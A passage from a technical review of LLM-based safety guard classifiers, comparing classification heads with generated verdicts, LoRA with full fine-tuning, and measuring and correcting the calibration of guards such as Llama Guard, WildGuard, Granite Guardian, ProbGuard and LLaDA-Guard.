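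Practice departs from this theory in at least two ways. Most prompts appear with one final label, which hides any disagreement among annotators, so a model with enough capacity can keep lowering its training loss by pushing each prompt's probability towards 0 or 1, which makes it overconfident. The model also learns the label frequencies of the training file. Aegis 2.0 includes a second file of 5,000 rows that repeat 3,363 unsafe prompts from the first. Adding it raises the share of "unsafe" labels from 50.7% to 59.1%, compared with 52.8% in the test set. A model that fitted those frequencies perfectly would label too many test prompts unsafe.

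The theory also assumes that only one output is correct, but a message may break two rules of a policy at once. Models do not necessarily split the probability evenly between two correct answers. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), the most likely correct choice on a list received on average 55 to 74 percentage points more probability than the least likely correct one.

Experiments support the prediction about format. Wiegreffe and colleagues mention a T5 model fine-tuned on question answering that generated one of the listed answers 99.4% of the time on a set of science questions. In Alderete and colleagues' tests, models trained to generate verdicts failed to name a label in fewer than 0.07% of outputs. Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a much larger model that they only prompted for a verdict, failed 2.57% of the time on Aegis 2.0 and 12% of the time on a set of forum posts. These rates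 are indirect evidence about format certainty because the software always picked the most likely token. A model that put 0.6 on "unsafe" and 0.4 on free-text openings would have had no failures.

### A new head or the old vocabulary

A classification head can output only class scores, so its output is certain to be in the right format even before training, and the entire loss depends on which class it chooses. The head starts from random values and learns the boundary between the classes, so the rest of the model only has to produce different internal states for safe and unsafe prompts.

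A generated verdict goes through the output layer that the model acquired in pretraining. For each token this layer holds a list of numbers, the row $w_i$, and the token's logit is the product $w_i \cdot f$, where $f$ is the model's final internal state. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) works out separate gradients for the two:

$$\nabla_f L = \sum_j (p_j - \mathbb{1}[j=v])\, w_j \qquad\qquad \nabla_{w_i} L = (p_i - \mathbb{1}[i=v])\, f$$

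Full fine-tuning can change both the output layer's rows and the internal state $f$. With LoRA, developers often freeze the output layer, as Alderete and colleagues did, so only $f$ can change. Each training step pushes $f$ towards the row for the correct verdict and away from the probability-weighted average of all rows. When the correct verdict is "unsafe", this also raises the logits of tokens with similar rows, probably including synonyms such as "harmful". Training therefore has to produce internal states that separate "unsafe" from its synonyms as well as from "safe".

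Alderete and colleagues expected this to put LoRA at a disadvantage when the model generates its verdict. The choice between the two verdicts, however, depends only on

$$z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}} = (w_{\text{unsafe}} - w_{\text{safe}}) \cdot f$$

which is a single fixed direction in a space of, in their models, 1,024 dimensions. LoRA changes the layers that produce $f$, so it can learn to put the information about safety in that direction. A head can pick its own direction, which matters most when the rest of the model cannot adapt.

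*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) trained small heads on the internal states of a chat model while keeping the model's own parameters frozen. On ToxicChat, the best head had an F1 of 84.5, against 77.8 for MULI, an earlier method that reads the model's existing output logits. This suggests that a frozen model's internal states contain information about safety that its logits do not show clearly. However, the two methods also differ in how they combine what they read, which may explain part of the gap.

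*Koa-decision* (2026) describes a design that falls between a head and a generated verdict. It adds a new token for each class to the vocabulary and trains the new rows together with the adapted weights. The loss applies only at that token's position. The new tokens have no meaning from pretraining, and training shuffles which token stands for which class, so the model has to read the assignment from the prompt.

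A model trained on particular verdict words does not seem to depend on them much. The preprint *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) reports that changing the requested answers from "0" and "1" to "yes" and "no" did not affect the performance of a model fine-tuned on one-token classification. The fine-tuned model's answers to individual examples also agreed more across the two formats than the base model's did. If training had only raised the logits of two tokens, changing the words should have hurt performance more.

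### A controlled comparison of heads and verdicts

Published guards usually differ in size, base model and training data as well as output format, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the format. In an October 2026 preprint, Alderete and colleagues, all at the company Fiddler AI, set out to remove these other differences.

The experiment used two models from the Ettin family, each with about 400 million parameters. One is an encoder, which processes each token using the text on both sides of it, and the other is a decoder, which uses only the text to the left, as text generators do. Both have 28 layers, the same vocabulary and the same 2 trillion tokens of pretraining data. The task was to label a user's prompt "safe" or "unsafe". The training set was the 29,095 rows of Aegis 2.0 that remained after the team removed prompts with missing text. For testing, the team dropped 219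 rows whose prompts also appeared in the training data, 34 of them with the opposite label, and kept 1,709.

The team trained the decoder with a head, with a generated verdict, and with a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. The encoder cannot write text, so it had only a head. They trained each version both with LoRA, which changed 8.1 million parameters plus any new head, and with full fine-tuning, which changed all 396 million. To measure the effect of chance, they repeated most combinations 15 times with different random seeds, and the two with reasons nine times. A generated verdict had two training positions per row, the verdict word and the token that ends the output.

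The table gives balanced accuracy on the test set, in per cent, averaged over 15 runs. The standard deviation between runs is in brackets.

| Model and output | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder, head | 78.0 (1.8) | 80.8 (0.9) |
| Decoder, generated verdict | 78.7 (2.0) | 81.3 (1.3) |
| Encoder, head | 82.6 (2.0) | 84.6 (0.4) |

Before training, the encoder scored 51.5% and the decoder 48.0%, about what guessing would give. The team took whichever of the two label words the model scored higher, so every prompt got a valid verdict. Malformed answers therefore don't explain these low scores, as they do Llama 2's zero on ToxicChat. The untrained models could not make the decision in this form, and training raised their scores by 30 to 35 points.

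Larger models perform better before training. With only a prompt, Ministral 3 8B Instruct scored 76.8% when it generated its verdict and 78.9% when the team compared the probabilities of the two label words. Much of that 2-point gap may come from the 2.57% of generated answers that named neither label, which counted as wrong. The trained models outperformed the prompted one, but not on most unfamiliar data.

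Size alone does not guarantee accurate verdicts before fine-tuning. In *SecureBreak*, Arazzi, Kembu and Nocera (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on chatbot responses that two people had labelled by hand. Before fine-tuning, the models were 57% to 63% accurate, while always answering "safe" would score about 60%. Fine-tuning with a form of LoRA raised their accuracy to between 76% and 83%. A classifier built on a model of only 0.5 billion parameters reached 90%, but its base model and training method also differed, so the result is not clear evidence in favour of classification heads.

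In Alderete and colleagues' matched comparison, replacing the head with a generated verdict changed the decoder's accuracy by less than a point. The generated verdict was 0.67 points better under LoRA (95% confidence interval −0.78 to 2.12) and 0.57 points better under full fine-tuning (−0.26 to 1.39). These intervals are too wide to rule out a difference of a point or so. LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by almost the same amount with either output, which suggests that, contrary to expectation, the frozen output layer did not hold it back. The generated-verdict models read only the first 128 tokens of a prompt, half as many as the models with heads, but the results barely changed on prompts short enough for both.

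Earlier studies had found larger differences. Alderete and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Li and colleagues in which a head on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model beat instruction tuning of the same model by 5 to 43 points. They also cite a 2025 study of patent classification by Yousefiramandi and Cooney, in which the head's advantage was not statistically significant and the two versions differed in LoRA rank and training length. In an older study by Schick and Schütze, reusing the model's own vocabulary beat adding a new head when there were few training examples, but the advantage shrank as the data grew.

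The intermediate results fit that last pattern. After 4,000 training rows, the generated verdict scored higher than the new head by 2.6 points under LoRA and 2.9 under full fine-tuning. By the end of training, the lead was under a point in both cases. A new head has to be trained from scratch, while the output weights for "safe" and "unsafe" already carry some meaning from pretraining. Alderete and colleagues treat these intermediate results as descriptive, and the early scores varied by 2 to 3 points between runs.

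The choice of model mattered more than the choice of output. When both models were fully fine-tuned with a head, the encoder beat the decoder by 3.9 points. Some of this gap may arise because the encoder's head used the average of the internal states over the whole prompt, while the decoder's head used only the last state. Adding a written reason after the verdict in the training target raised the LoRA decoder's accuracy by 4 points.

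### LoRA, full fine-tuning and the learning rate

Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 points in all three rows of the table. Alderete and colleagues set the learning rates in advance, following earlier research in which LoRA worked best at about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning. They also decided in advance to call the two methods equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference was entirely within 2 points of zero. On the encoder, full fine-tuning led by 2.06 points, with an interval from 1.17 to 2.95, so it was ahead, but not clearly by more than the 2-point margin.

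The team then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder, scoring them on separate validation data. Both methods did best at a quarter of their original rate, where LoRA gained 3.4 points and full fine-tuning gained 0.2. At five times the original rates, LoRA's accuracy fell to 68%, while full fine-tuning still reached 83%. With the better rates and 15 new runs each, LoRA scored 84.4% on the test set and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The interval for the difference now lay well inside the margin, so the two counted as equivalent.

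This result covers only the encoder with a head. The team did not search for the decoder's best learning rates, so we don't know whether LoRA can match full fine-tuning on generated verdicts. When they retrained the LoRA decoder with a generated verdict at half its original rate, its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 80.4%, close to the 81.3% of full fine-tuning at its original rate. The comparison between heads and generated verdicts has the same weakness, because it used one learning rate for both outputs and the best rate for each may differ.

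Untuned learning rates may also explain why full fine-tuning did worse than updating a few neurons in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026). Ji, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 10,000 examples from WildGuard, a set of prompts and responses with safety labels. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.7%, while updating only the weights of 90 neurons, fewer than one in 10,000, raised it to 82.8%. Both methods used the same learning rate and other settings. In the same paper, full fine-tuning on maths problems cut the model's score on a maths benchmark from 49.6% to 31.4%, which suggests that those settings were a poor fit for full fine-tuning.

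## Whether the verdict's probability can be trusted

Accuracy measures only whether verdicts are right. Many systems also use the verdict's probability, for example to block messages that score above 0.9 and send those between 0.5 and 0.9 to a human reviewer. This works as intended only if about nine in ten messages that score 0.9 are unsafe.

### Reading a score from the verdict token

The usual method takes the logits of the two label words and applies the softmax to those two alone:

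$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

Rescaling the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" to sum to 1 is exact conditioning on the two permitted first tokens, so the score depends only on the gap between their logits. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. The score doesn't reflect format certainty, which is the total probability on the two tokens before rescaling. The chat model with 0.18 on "unsafe" and 0.02 on "safe" gets a score of 0.9, the same as a guard with 0.9 and 0.1. For a guard with a format certainty near 1, rescaling barely changes the probabilities.

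Granite Guardian answers "Yes" for a risk and "No" otherwise, and its vocabulary has several spellings of each. Padhi and colleagues take the 20 most likely first tokens, ignore capitals and surrounding spaces, and add up the probabilities of tokens containing "yes" and of those containing "no". They then rescale the two sums to add to one. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.15 and "No" 0.42. Using only "Yes" and "No" gives a risk of 0.40/0.82 = 0.49, while summing the spellings gives 0.55/0.97 = 0.57. The label still comes from the first generated token, which is most likely "No" here, so the guard could return "No" with a 57% probability of risk. Taken literally, the rule also counts tokens such as "not" and "know" as "no", but these should be very rare after training.

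### Expected calibration error

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, the probability of the verdict the guard chose, which with two labels lies between 0.5 and 1. In each bin it compares the average confidence with the share of correct verdicts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N} \,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\big|$$

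Here $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a guard classifies 100 messages. One bin has 60 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 48 (80%) are right. The other has 40 with an average confidence of 0.65, of which 28 (70%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The guard in this example is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, and the total doesn't show the difference. Errors can also cancel within a bin because each bin mixes both verdicts. Suppose a bin holds equal numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, all with a confidence of 0.9. If every "safe" verdict is right and 80% of the "unsafe" ones are, the bin's accuracy is 90%, so it adds nothing to the ECE. But the messages to which the guard gives a 0.9 probability of being unsafe are unsafe only 80% of the time.

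### Why training should produce calibrated scores

In theory, a guard trained with cross-entropy should give calibrated scores. Its average loss on a given kind of message is lowest when its score equals the share of those messages labelled "unsafe", a property that makes cross-entropy a proper scoring rule. If training reaches this minimum and the messages in use resemble the training data, the guard will be calibrated without any further step.

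The claim about the minimum is mathematically true, but its two conditions often don't hold. A guard can lower its loss on a finite training file by becoming more confident. Suppose it classifies every training message correctly with a logit gap of 2. Doubling every gap to 4 cuts the average training loss from 0.18 bits to 0.03. On new messages, where the guard is right 85% of the time, the same doubling raises the average loss from 0.62 bits to 0.89, although every verdict stays the same.

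Each further pass over the data can widen the gaps in this way. Padhi and colleagues trained Granite Guardian for up to seven passes but kept the version with the lowest cross-entropy on separate validation data, where overconfidence raises the loss. Llama Guard was trained for only one pass, and its scores were still poorly calibrated in the tests described below, so repeated passes can't be the whole explanation.

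Disagreement between annotators can also make the probability misleading. Three people labelled each of Granite Guardian's human-annotated examples, and their agreement ranged from 0.67 on whether a response involved jailbreaking to 0.89 on whether a prompt was unethical. If a developer keeps only the majority label, even a perfectly trained guard predicts how likely a majority of annotators is to call a message unsafe, rather than the share of people who would. When 70% of people would call a message unsafe, a majority of three annotators does so 78% of the time, and a majority of a larger panel does so more often. A guard calibrated to the three-annotator majority labels would give this message 0.78, which overstates how many people would object.

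Live messages also differ from the training data, at least in that fewer of them are harmful. Suppose half the training messages but only 1% of live messages are unsafe, and nothing else differs. A score of 0.9 then corresponds to a true probability of about 8%, because the odds shrink by a factor of 99, from 9:1 to 1:11. Developers often raise the share of unsafe examples in their training data on purpose. In one round of annotation, an early version of Granite Guardian flagged only 409 of 11,000 chatbot responses. Padhi and colleagues chose 400 flagged and 600 unflagged responses for labelling, which raised the flagged share from about 4% to 40%.

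### Measured calibration

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the ECE of nine guards with 7 to 13 billion parameters on twelve public datasets, using the scores from the two label words and 15 bins. The table gives the ECE, in per cent, of the six guards that can classify prompts. Aegis Guard comes from NVIDIA and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI.

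| Guard | Prompts, 7 sets | Prompts, 5 mixed sets | Responses, 4 sets | Jailbreak prompts | Responses to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 19.7 | 22.7 | 69.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 23.2 | 59.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 19.2 | 24.0 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7 | 19.7 | 26.1 | 40.4 | 21.5 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0 | 15.5 | 19.4 | 54.4 | 12.1 |
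| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 34.9 | 13.1 |

Liu and colleagues consider an ECE above 10% poor, and every average in the first three columns exceeds that. The lowest average they found for responses is also above 10%, at 11.4% for MD-Judge, one of the three guards that judge only responses.

The average over all seven prompt sets is hard to interpret because two of them, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, contain only unsafe messages. A guard that is perfectly calibrated on mixed traffic would appear miscalibrated on these two, because all of the messages it scores 0.8 would be unsafe, rather than about 80% of them. In the second column, which averages the other five sets, WildGuard no longer leads and the six guards lie between 15% and 21%.

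The same guard can also be well calibrated on one dataset and poorly calibrated on another. WildGuard's ECE was 5.0% on XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that resemble them, and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation data.

The main fault was overconfidence. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, while the Aegis guards and MD-Judge were less extreme. The three Llama Guards usually erred towards "safe". On WildGuard's test prompts, they missed 35% to 61% of the unsafe ones and flagged only 2% to 4% of the harmless ones. But on HarmBench's responses, Llama Guard 3 erred towards "unsafe", flagging 35% of the harmless ones and missing 4% of the unsafe ones.

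Jailbreaks are prompts disguised to get past a chatbot's safety training. All six guards had a higher ECE on jailbreak prompts than on the responses to them, by 19 to 42 percentage points. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the responses do. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, because the Llama Guards' ECE was also high on short prompts.

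WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% on the jailbreak prompts but had an ECE of 34.9%, which Liu and colleagues cite as a reason to doubt its reliability. Most of that error may be underconfidence. If all the prompts are unsafe, as HarmBench's plain prompts are, that F1 means WildGuard caught about 87% of them. The 13% it missed can account for at most 13 points of the ECE, so at least 22 points would have to come from correct "unsafe" verdicts given with too little confidence.

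Liu and colleagues also split the jailbreak responses by the chatbot that wrote them. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% on Qwen's responses to 37.3% on Koala's. Each subset has only 33 to 69 responses, which leaves just a few verdicts in many of the 15 bins, and chance alone would produce a sizeable ECE.

A later paper, *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), found large differences in calibration between families of guard models. It tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses with human labels. Expected calibration error was 5% for the smaller Granite Guardian and 9% for the larger, compared with 28% and 26% for Llama Guard 3 and 48% for both sizes of ShieldGemma. Granite Guardian's developers chose the version with the lowest validation loss, which may have helped its calibration, but the families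 also differ in training data and base model.

A model that classifies well may still be poorly calibrated. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers in their tests, but its probabilities were less reliable than those of their own LLaDA-Guard, which had an average expected calibration error of 8.75%.

### Inputs with no content

The theoretical argument gives no reason to expect a sensible score for inputs very unlike the training data. Liu and colleagues gave the guards two harmless prompts, one containing only a space and the other only the word "unsafe". The table shows the probability of "safe", in per cent.

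| Guard | A lone space | The word "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5 | 18.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9 | 83.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5 | 53.1 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 29.4 | 9.5 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 53.1 | 16.5 |
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 92.0 |

The defensive Aegis Guard gave a blank message a 71% probability of being unsafe. The single word "unsafe" in the text to be classified lowered the probability of "safe" in every guard, from above 50% to below 20% in two of them. This suggests that some guards react to the label word itself.

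Liu and colleagues also tested the three Llama Guards as judges of responses, using 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replacing every response with a space. A blank response cannot be harmful, so the prompt should make no difference. With the safe prompts, the average probability of "safe" was 62% to 63%. With the unsafe prompts, it was 29% for Llama Guard, 21.5% for Llama Guard 2 and 16.4% for Llama Guard 3.

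A guard trained with a proper scoring rule can still learn to judge a response by its prompt. In training data, harmful responses probably follow harmful prompts much more often than they follow harmless ones, so relying on the prompt lowers the average loss. The resulting probabilities can be accurate on data like the training set and still be wrong whenever a chatbot responds to a harmful request with a harmless answer or no answer.

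### Rescaling the scores

Developers can adjust a guard's scores without retraining it. For a score $s$, the log-odds $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ equal the gap between the two logits. Temperature scaling divides this gap by a constant $T$:

$$\ln\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With $T = 2$, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.6 becomes 0.55. The developer chooses the $T$ that minimises cross-entropy on labelled validation messages. The same theoretical argument applies, but it works better here because $T$ is a single number and cannot memorise the validation set.

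Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It uses $s_0$, the guard's score for a content-free input such as a space, as an estimate of its bias, and subtracts that bias:

$$\ln\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \ln\frac{s}{1-s} - \ln\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}$$

This resembles Holtzman and colleagues' correction, which divides each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral text. The shift can be large. For example, Llama Guard 2 gives a single space a score of 0.011, so after the correction every message that originally scored above 0.011 counts as unsafe.

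Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works best for prompts and temperature scaling for responses. Much of the evidence for the claim about prompts comes from the two datasets with only unsafe messages, where any shift towards "unsafe" lowers the ECE. The next table averages their results, in per cent, over the five datasets with both safe and unsafe messages.

| Guard | Original scores | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
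|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 19.7 | 17.1 | 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 20.7 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 19.9 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 19.7 | 19.7 | 15.2 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 15.5 | 15.3 | 15.7 |
| WildGuard | 18.1 | 16.8 | 33.7 |

On these sets, contextual calibration helped only two of the six guards and nearly doubled WildGuard's ECE. Temperature scaling slightly helped five of the six guards, but Liu and colleagues chose $T$ using XSTest, which is also one of the five sets. On responses, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine guards (Llama Guard's fell from 22.7% to 19.4%) but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%.

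Temperature scaling works better when the validation data resemble the data the model will judge in use. On WildGuard's test prompts, a temperature chosen on XSTest left Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error (ECE) almost unchanged at 20.4%, while one chosen on just 100 examples from WildGuard's own training data reduced it to 16.4%. Pinneri and Louizos used temperature scaling to cut the larger Llama Guard 3 model's ECE from 25.6% to 17.4%. The best temperature for this model was 5, the highest value they allowed. For Granite Guardian, the best temperature was close to 1, and scaling did not help.

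### Calibration and ranking

Neither temperature scaling nor contextual calibration changes the order of the scores, so an unsafe message that scores below a harmless one stays below it, and the guard's ROC-AUC stays the same. Temperature scaling also leaves every verdict unchanged at a threshold of 0.5, because dividing the log-odds by $T$ cannot change their sign. In Pinneri and Louizos's tests, accuracy and F1 were identical before and after scaling for every guard. Contextual calibration can change verdicts, but a developer could get the same verdicts by moving the threshold.

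A guard can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If 10% of messages are unsafe and a guard gives every message a score of 0.1, its ECE is zero, but its scores don't separate unsafe messages from safe ones. Something similar could have happened with ShieldGemma, whose accuracy on BeaverTails was about 48%. With no limit on the temperature, temperature scaling could have pushed all its scores towards 0.5 and lowered its ECE to about 2% without correcting any verdicts.

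Rescaling works well when a guard already ranks messages well and its scores are spread out. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), rescaling with a single temperature reduced the expected calibration error of a guard trained only on labels from 4.3% to 1.5%. In the same paper, 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before its verdict were at zero or one. Rescaling cannot separate messages with the same score, so a developer using that guard has little room to choose a threshold with very few false positives.

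### Training for better probabilities

Changing a guard's training can improve both its ranking and its calibration. Pinneri and Louizos trained guards to give a response and its paraphrases the same score. Unlike temperature scaling, which cannot raise accuracy, this training raised it on BeaverTails for five of the six guards. It also lowered Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error (ECE) by 35% in the smaller model and 28% in the larger. But it raised Granite Guardian's ECE from 5% to 9% in the smaller model and from 9% to 13% in the larger.

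The main effect of the training was probably to make the scores less extreme, which helps an overconfident guard model and harms a calibrated one. After the training, the best temperatures for Granite Guardian were 0.75 and 0.57, both below 1, which means its scores had become underconfident.

*UniGuard* (2026) trains a guard with a loss that penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, on the grounds that a system can send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. The training data present the same case in several formats, and the loss compares the guard's confidence on one version with the probability it gives the correct label on the others.

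In *ProbGuard*, an August 2026 preprint, Huang, Yao and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no labels with frequencies. ProbGuard estimates the probability that a chatbot's response will be unsafe once finished, based only on its opening. To make the training targets, the team stopped a chatbot after 5 to 15 tokens and generated 16 continuations from that point. A separate judge model classified each continuation, and the target was the fraction classified as unsafe, so 4 out of 16 gave a target of 0.25. They trained ProbGuard on these fractions with cross-entropy, so for an opening with a target of 0.25, the loss is lowest when ProbGuard predicts 0.25.

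ProbGuard also receives more information than an ordinary guard, which receives only the tokens the chatbot chose. Its input at each step is a single vector that combines the chatbot's 50 most likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If a refusal was a likely opening, the input reflects this even when the chatbot picked another word.

The team tested ProbGuard on three chatbots and three sets of prompts, comparing its estimates after ten tokens with the frequencies from sampled continuations. Its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.7% to 9.9%, while Llama Guard 3's ranged from 23% to 42%. Another method, ShieldHead, had a slightly lower ECE than ProbGuard in one of the nine combinations, 9.4% against 9.9%, although the abstract claims that ProbGuard had the best calibration in all nine.

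The comparison favours ProbGuard because it was trained on the same kind of targets as the test uses, while Llama Guard 3 was trained to classify existing text. The targets also depend on the team's own judge model, which matched human labels on 94.3% of responses in one of the datasets. ProbGuard's low ECE therefore shows that it predicts this judge's verdicts well, including some of the judge's mistakes.

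Most of the improvement seems to come from the targets rather than the chatbot's probabilities. Huang and colleagues trained another version of ProbGuard on the same targets but gave it only the tokens the chatbot chose. On one set of prompts, its ECE was 1.8%, 4.1% and 0.6% for the three chatbots, compared with 2.5%, 2.8% and 0.7% for the full system. The full system had a lower average squared error on all three, so the chatbot's probabilities may still improve its estimates for individual responses.

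## What a one-word label fails to teach, and richer training targets

ProbGuard's frequency targets hold more information than yes-or-no labels, but each is still a single number. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so the 29,095 labels that Alderete and colleagues trained on hold at most about 3.6 kilobytes in total. Some researchers argue that so little information lets a guard learn the wrong features, and they have trained guards to predict more than the verdict.

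### Shortcuts that satisfy the loss

The loss on a verdict depends only on the probability of the correct label, so a model can lower it by using any feature that separates safe from unsafe training messages. If most training messages containing "kill" are unsafe, a guard can do well by reacting to the word, and it may then flag a question about how to kill a mosquito. That question comes from PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording. In a test by Lek and colleagues, WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of the PHTest prompts.

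Lek and colleagues also gave guards progressively longer portions of one prompt and recorded the probability of "unsafe" after each addition. In one prompt, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdicts of guards built on ordinary left-to-right models, and moving the phrase could reverse those verdicts. A single phrase often does make a request harmful, so a sudden jump in the probability isn't a fault in itself, but it is harder to justify a verdict that depends on the phrase's position.

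Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) explain in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* why more training often fails to remove a shortcut. The size of the gradient on the correct verdict's logit is proportional to $1 - p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability the model gives that verdict, so the gradient is fifty times smaller at $p_v = 0.99$ than at $p_v = 0.5$. Once a shortcut fits most of the training data, those examples have almost no further effect. Examples that the shortcut gets wrong still produce large gradients, but a big model can memorise them individually without learning a better rule.

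Li and colleagues measured this on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, with toxic comments about Black people as the exceptions. In a model trained on labels, the gradient on most comments soon fell almost to zero. The gradient on the exceptions started high and later fell too.

### Predicting the text from the label

Li and colleagues' remedy is to reverse the prediction. A generative classifier estimates how probable the text $x$ is under each label, and Bayes' rule turns the two estimates into a verdict:

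$$\ln\frac{p(\text{unsafe} \mid x)}{p(\text{safe} \mid x)} = \ln p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \ln p(x \mid \text{safe}) + \ln\frac{p(\text{unsafe})}{p(\text{safe})}$$

Suppose a message has a log-probability of −52 under "unsafe" and −55 under "safe", a difference of 3. If safe and unsafe messages are equally common, the last term is zero and the message has a 0.95 probability of being unsafe. If only 1% of messages are unsafe, the last term is −4.6 and the probability drops to 0.17.

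A model trained this way has to predict every word, so a shortcut phrase accounts for only a small part of its loss. Li and colleagues trained a small text generator with a special label token at the start of each comment. To classify a new comment, they ran the model once with each label and chose the label that made the comment more probable. For comparison, they trained one copy of the same architecture to predict the label from the comment, and another to predict the comment and then the label. The table gives percentage accuracy on CivilComments. The worst group is the subgroup of comments on which a model is least accurate.

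| What the model learns to predict | All comments | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| The label from the comment | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| The comment, then the label | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| The comment from the label | 79.8 | 61.4 |

Learning to predict the comment improved results on the worst group only when the model predicted it from the label, and overall accuracy then fell by about 12 points. The copy that predicted the comment before the label did no better on the worst group than the copy trained on labels alone.

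The size of the benefit also depends on which baseline is used. An encoder trained on labels reached 53.3% accuracy on the worst group, or 58.1% when training drew equally on toxic and harmless comments, with overall accuracy of about 90% in both cases. The generative classifier beat the balanced encoder by only 3.3 points. All these models started from random parameters, whereas guards start from pretrained models, which may already have learned better features. On artificial data, Li and colleagues found that the generative method did worse than the label-based one when the truly informative feature was noisy, so neither method is better in general.

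### LLaDA-Guard

Lek and colleagues applied the idea to safety with LLaDA-Guard, published in September 2026. Its base, LLaDA, is a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token. If $x_M$ is the text to be judged and $x_{\bar M}$ is the visible context, the score is

$$s = \log p(x_M \mid x_{\bar M}, \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x_M \mid x_{\bar M}, \text{safe})$$

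The context for a prompt is only the label, while the context for a response also includes the prompt. The verdict is "unsafe" if $s$ is positive, which assumes that both labels are equally common.

A masked diffusion model cannot compute these probabilities exactly. LLaDA-Guard estimates them by hiding a random subset $S_k$, with $m$ of the $n$ tokens in $x_M$, adding up the log-probabilities the model gives to the hidden tokens, and scaling the sum up to the full length of the text:

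$$\hat{\ell}(y) = \frac{n}{mK} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in S_k} \log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens}, y)$$

The default hides 15% of the tokens and averages over $K = 3$ subsets. For a 100-token message, each subset has 15 tokens, and the estimate multiplies their sum by 100/15, or about 6.7.

The training loss has two parts, $L = L_{\text{mod}} + \lambda L_{\text{gen}}$. $L_{\text{mod}}$ is the cross-entropy between the human label and the probability computed from $s$. Its gradient passes through the predictions of many tokens, but it is still a loss on a one-bit label. A model could lower it by changing only how probable the phrase "credit card details" is under each label. The second part, $L_{\text{gen}} = -\hat{\ell}(y^*)$, is low only when the text as a whole is probable under the correct label $y^*$, so it makes the model account for the rest of the message.

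Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with twelve other guards. The table shows some of the results, all multiplied by 100. F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve are averages over six test sets, and expected calibration error (ECE) is an average over those six and PHTest.

| Guard | F1 | Area under precision-recall curve | ECE | Accuracy on PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.91 | 92.66 | 8.75 | 87.92 |
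| WildGuard 7B | 84.83 | 92.73 | 10.91 | 77.03 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.75 | 94.06 | 13.84 | 80.21 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.05 | 87.34 | 9.51 | 94.80 |

LLaDA-Guard's F1 is only 0.08 points higher than WildGuard's, and Qwen3Guard ranks messages better. LLaDA-Guard's calibration error is much lower than Qwen3Guard's but close to Llama Guard 3's. All the prompts in PHTest are harmless, which distorts a calibration average, but LLaDA-Guard still has a lower error (7.7%) than WildGuard (8.8%) or Qwen3Guard (12.2%) when that set is excluded. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flags fewer PHTest prompts than LLaDA-Guard does, but its F1 is much lower. LLaDA-Guard balances the four measures well but has no clear lead in accuracy.

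### How much the objective explains

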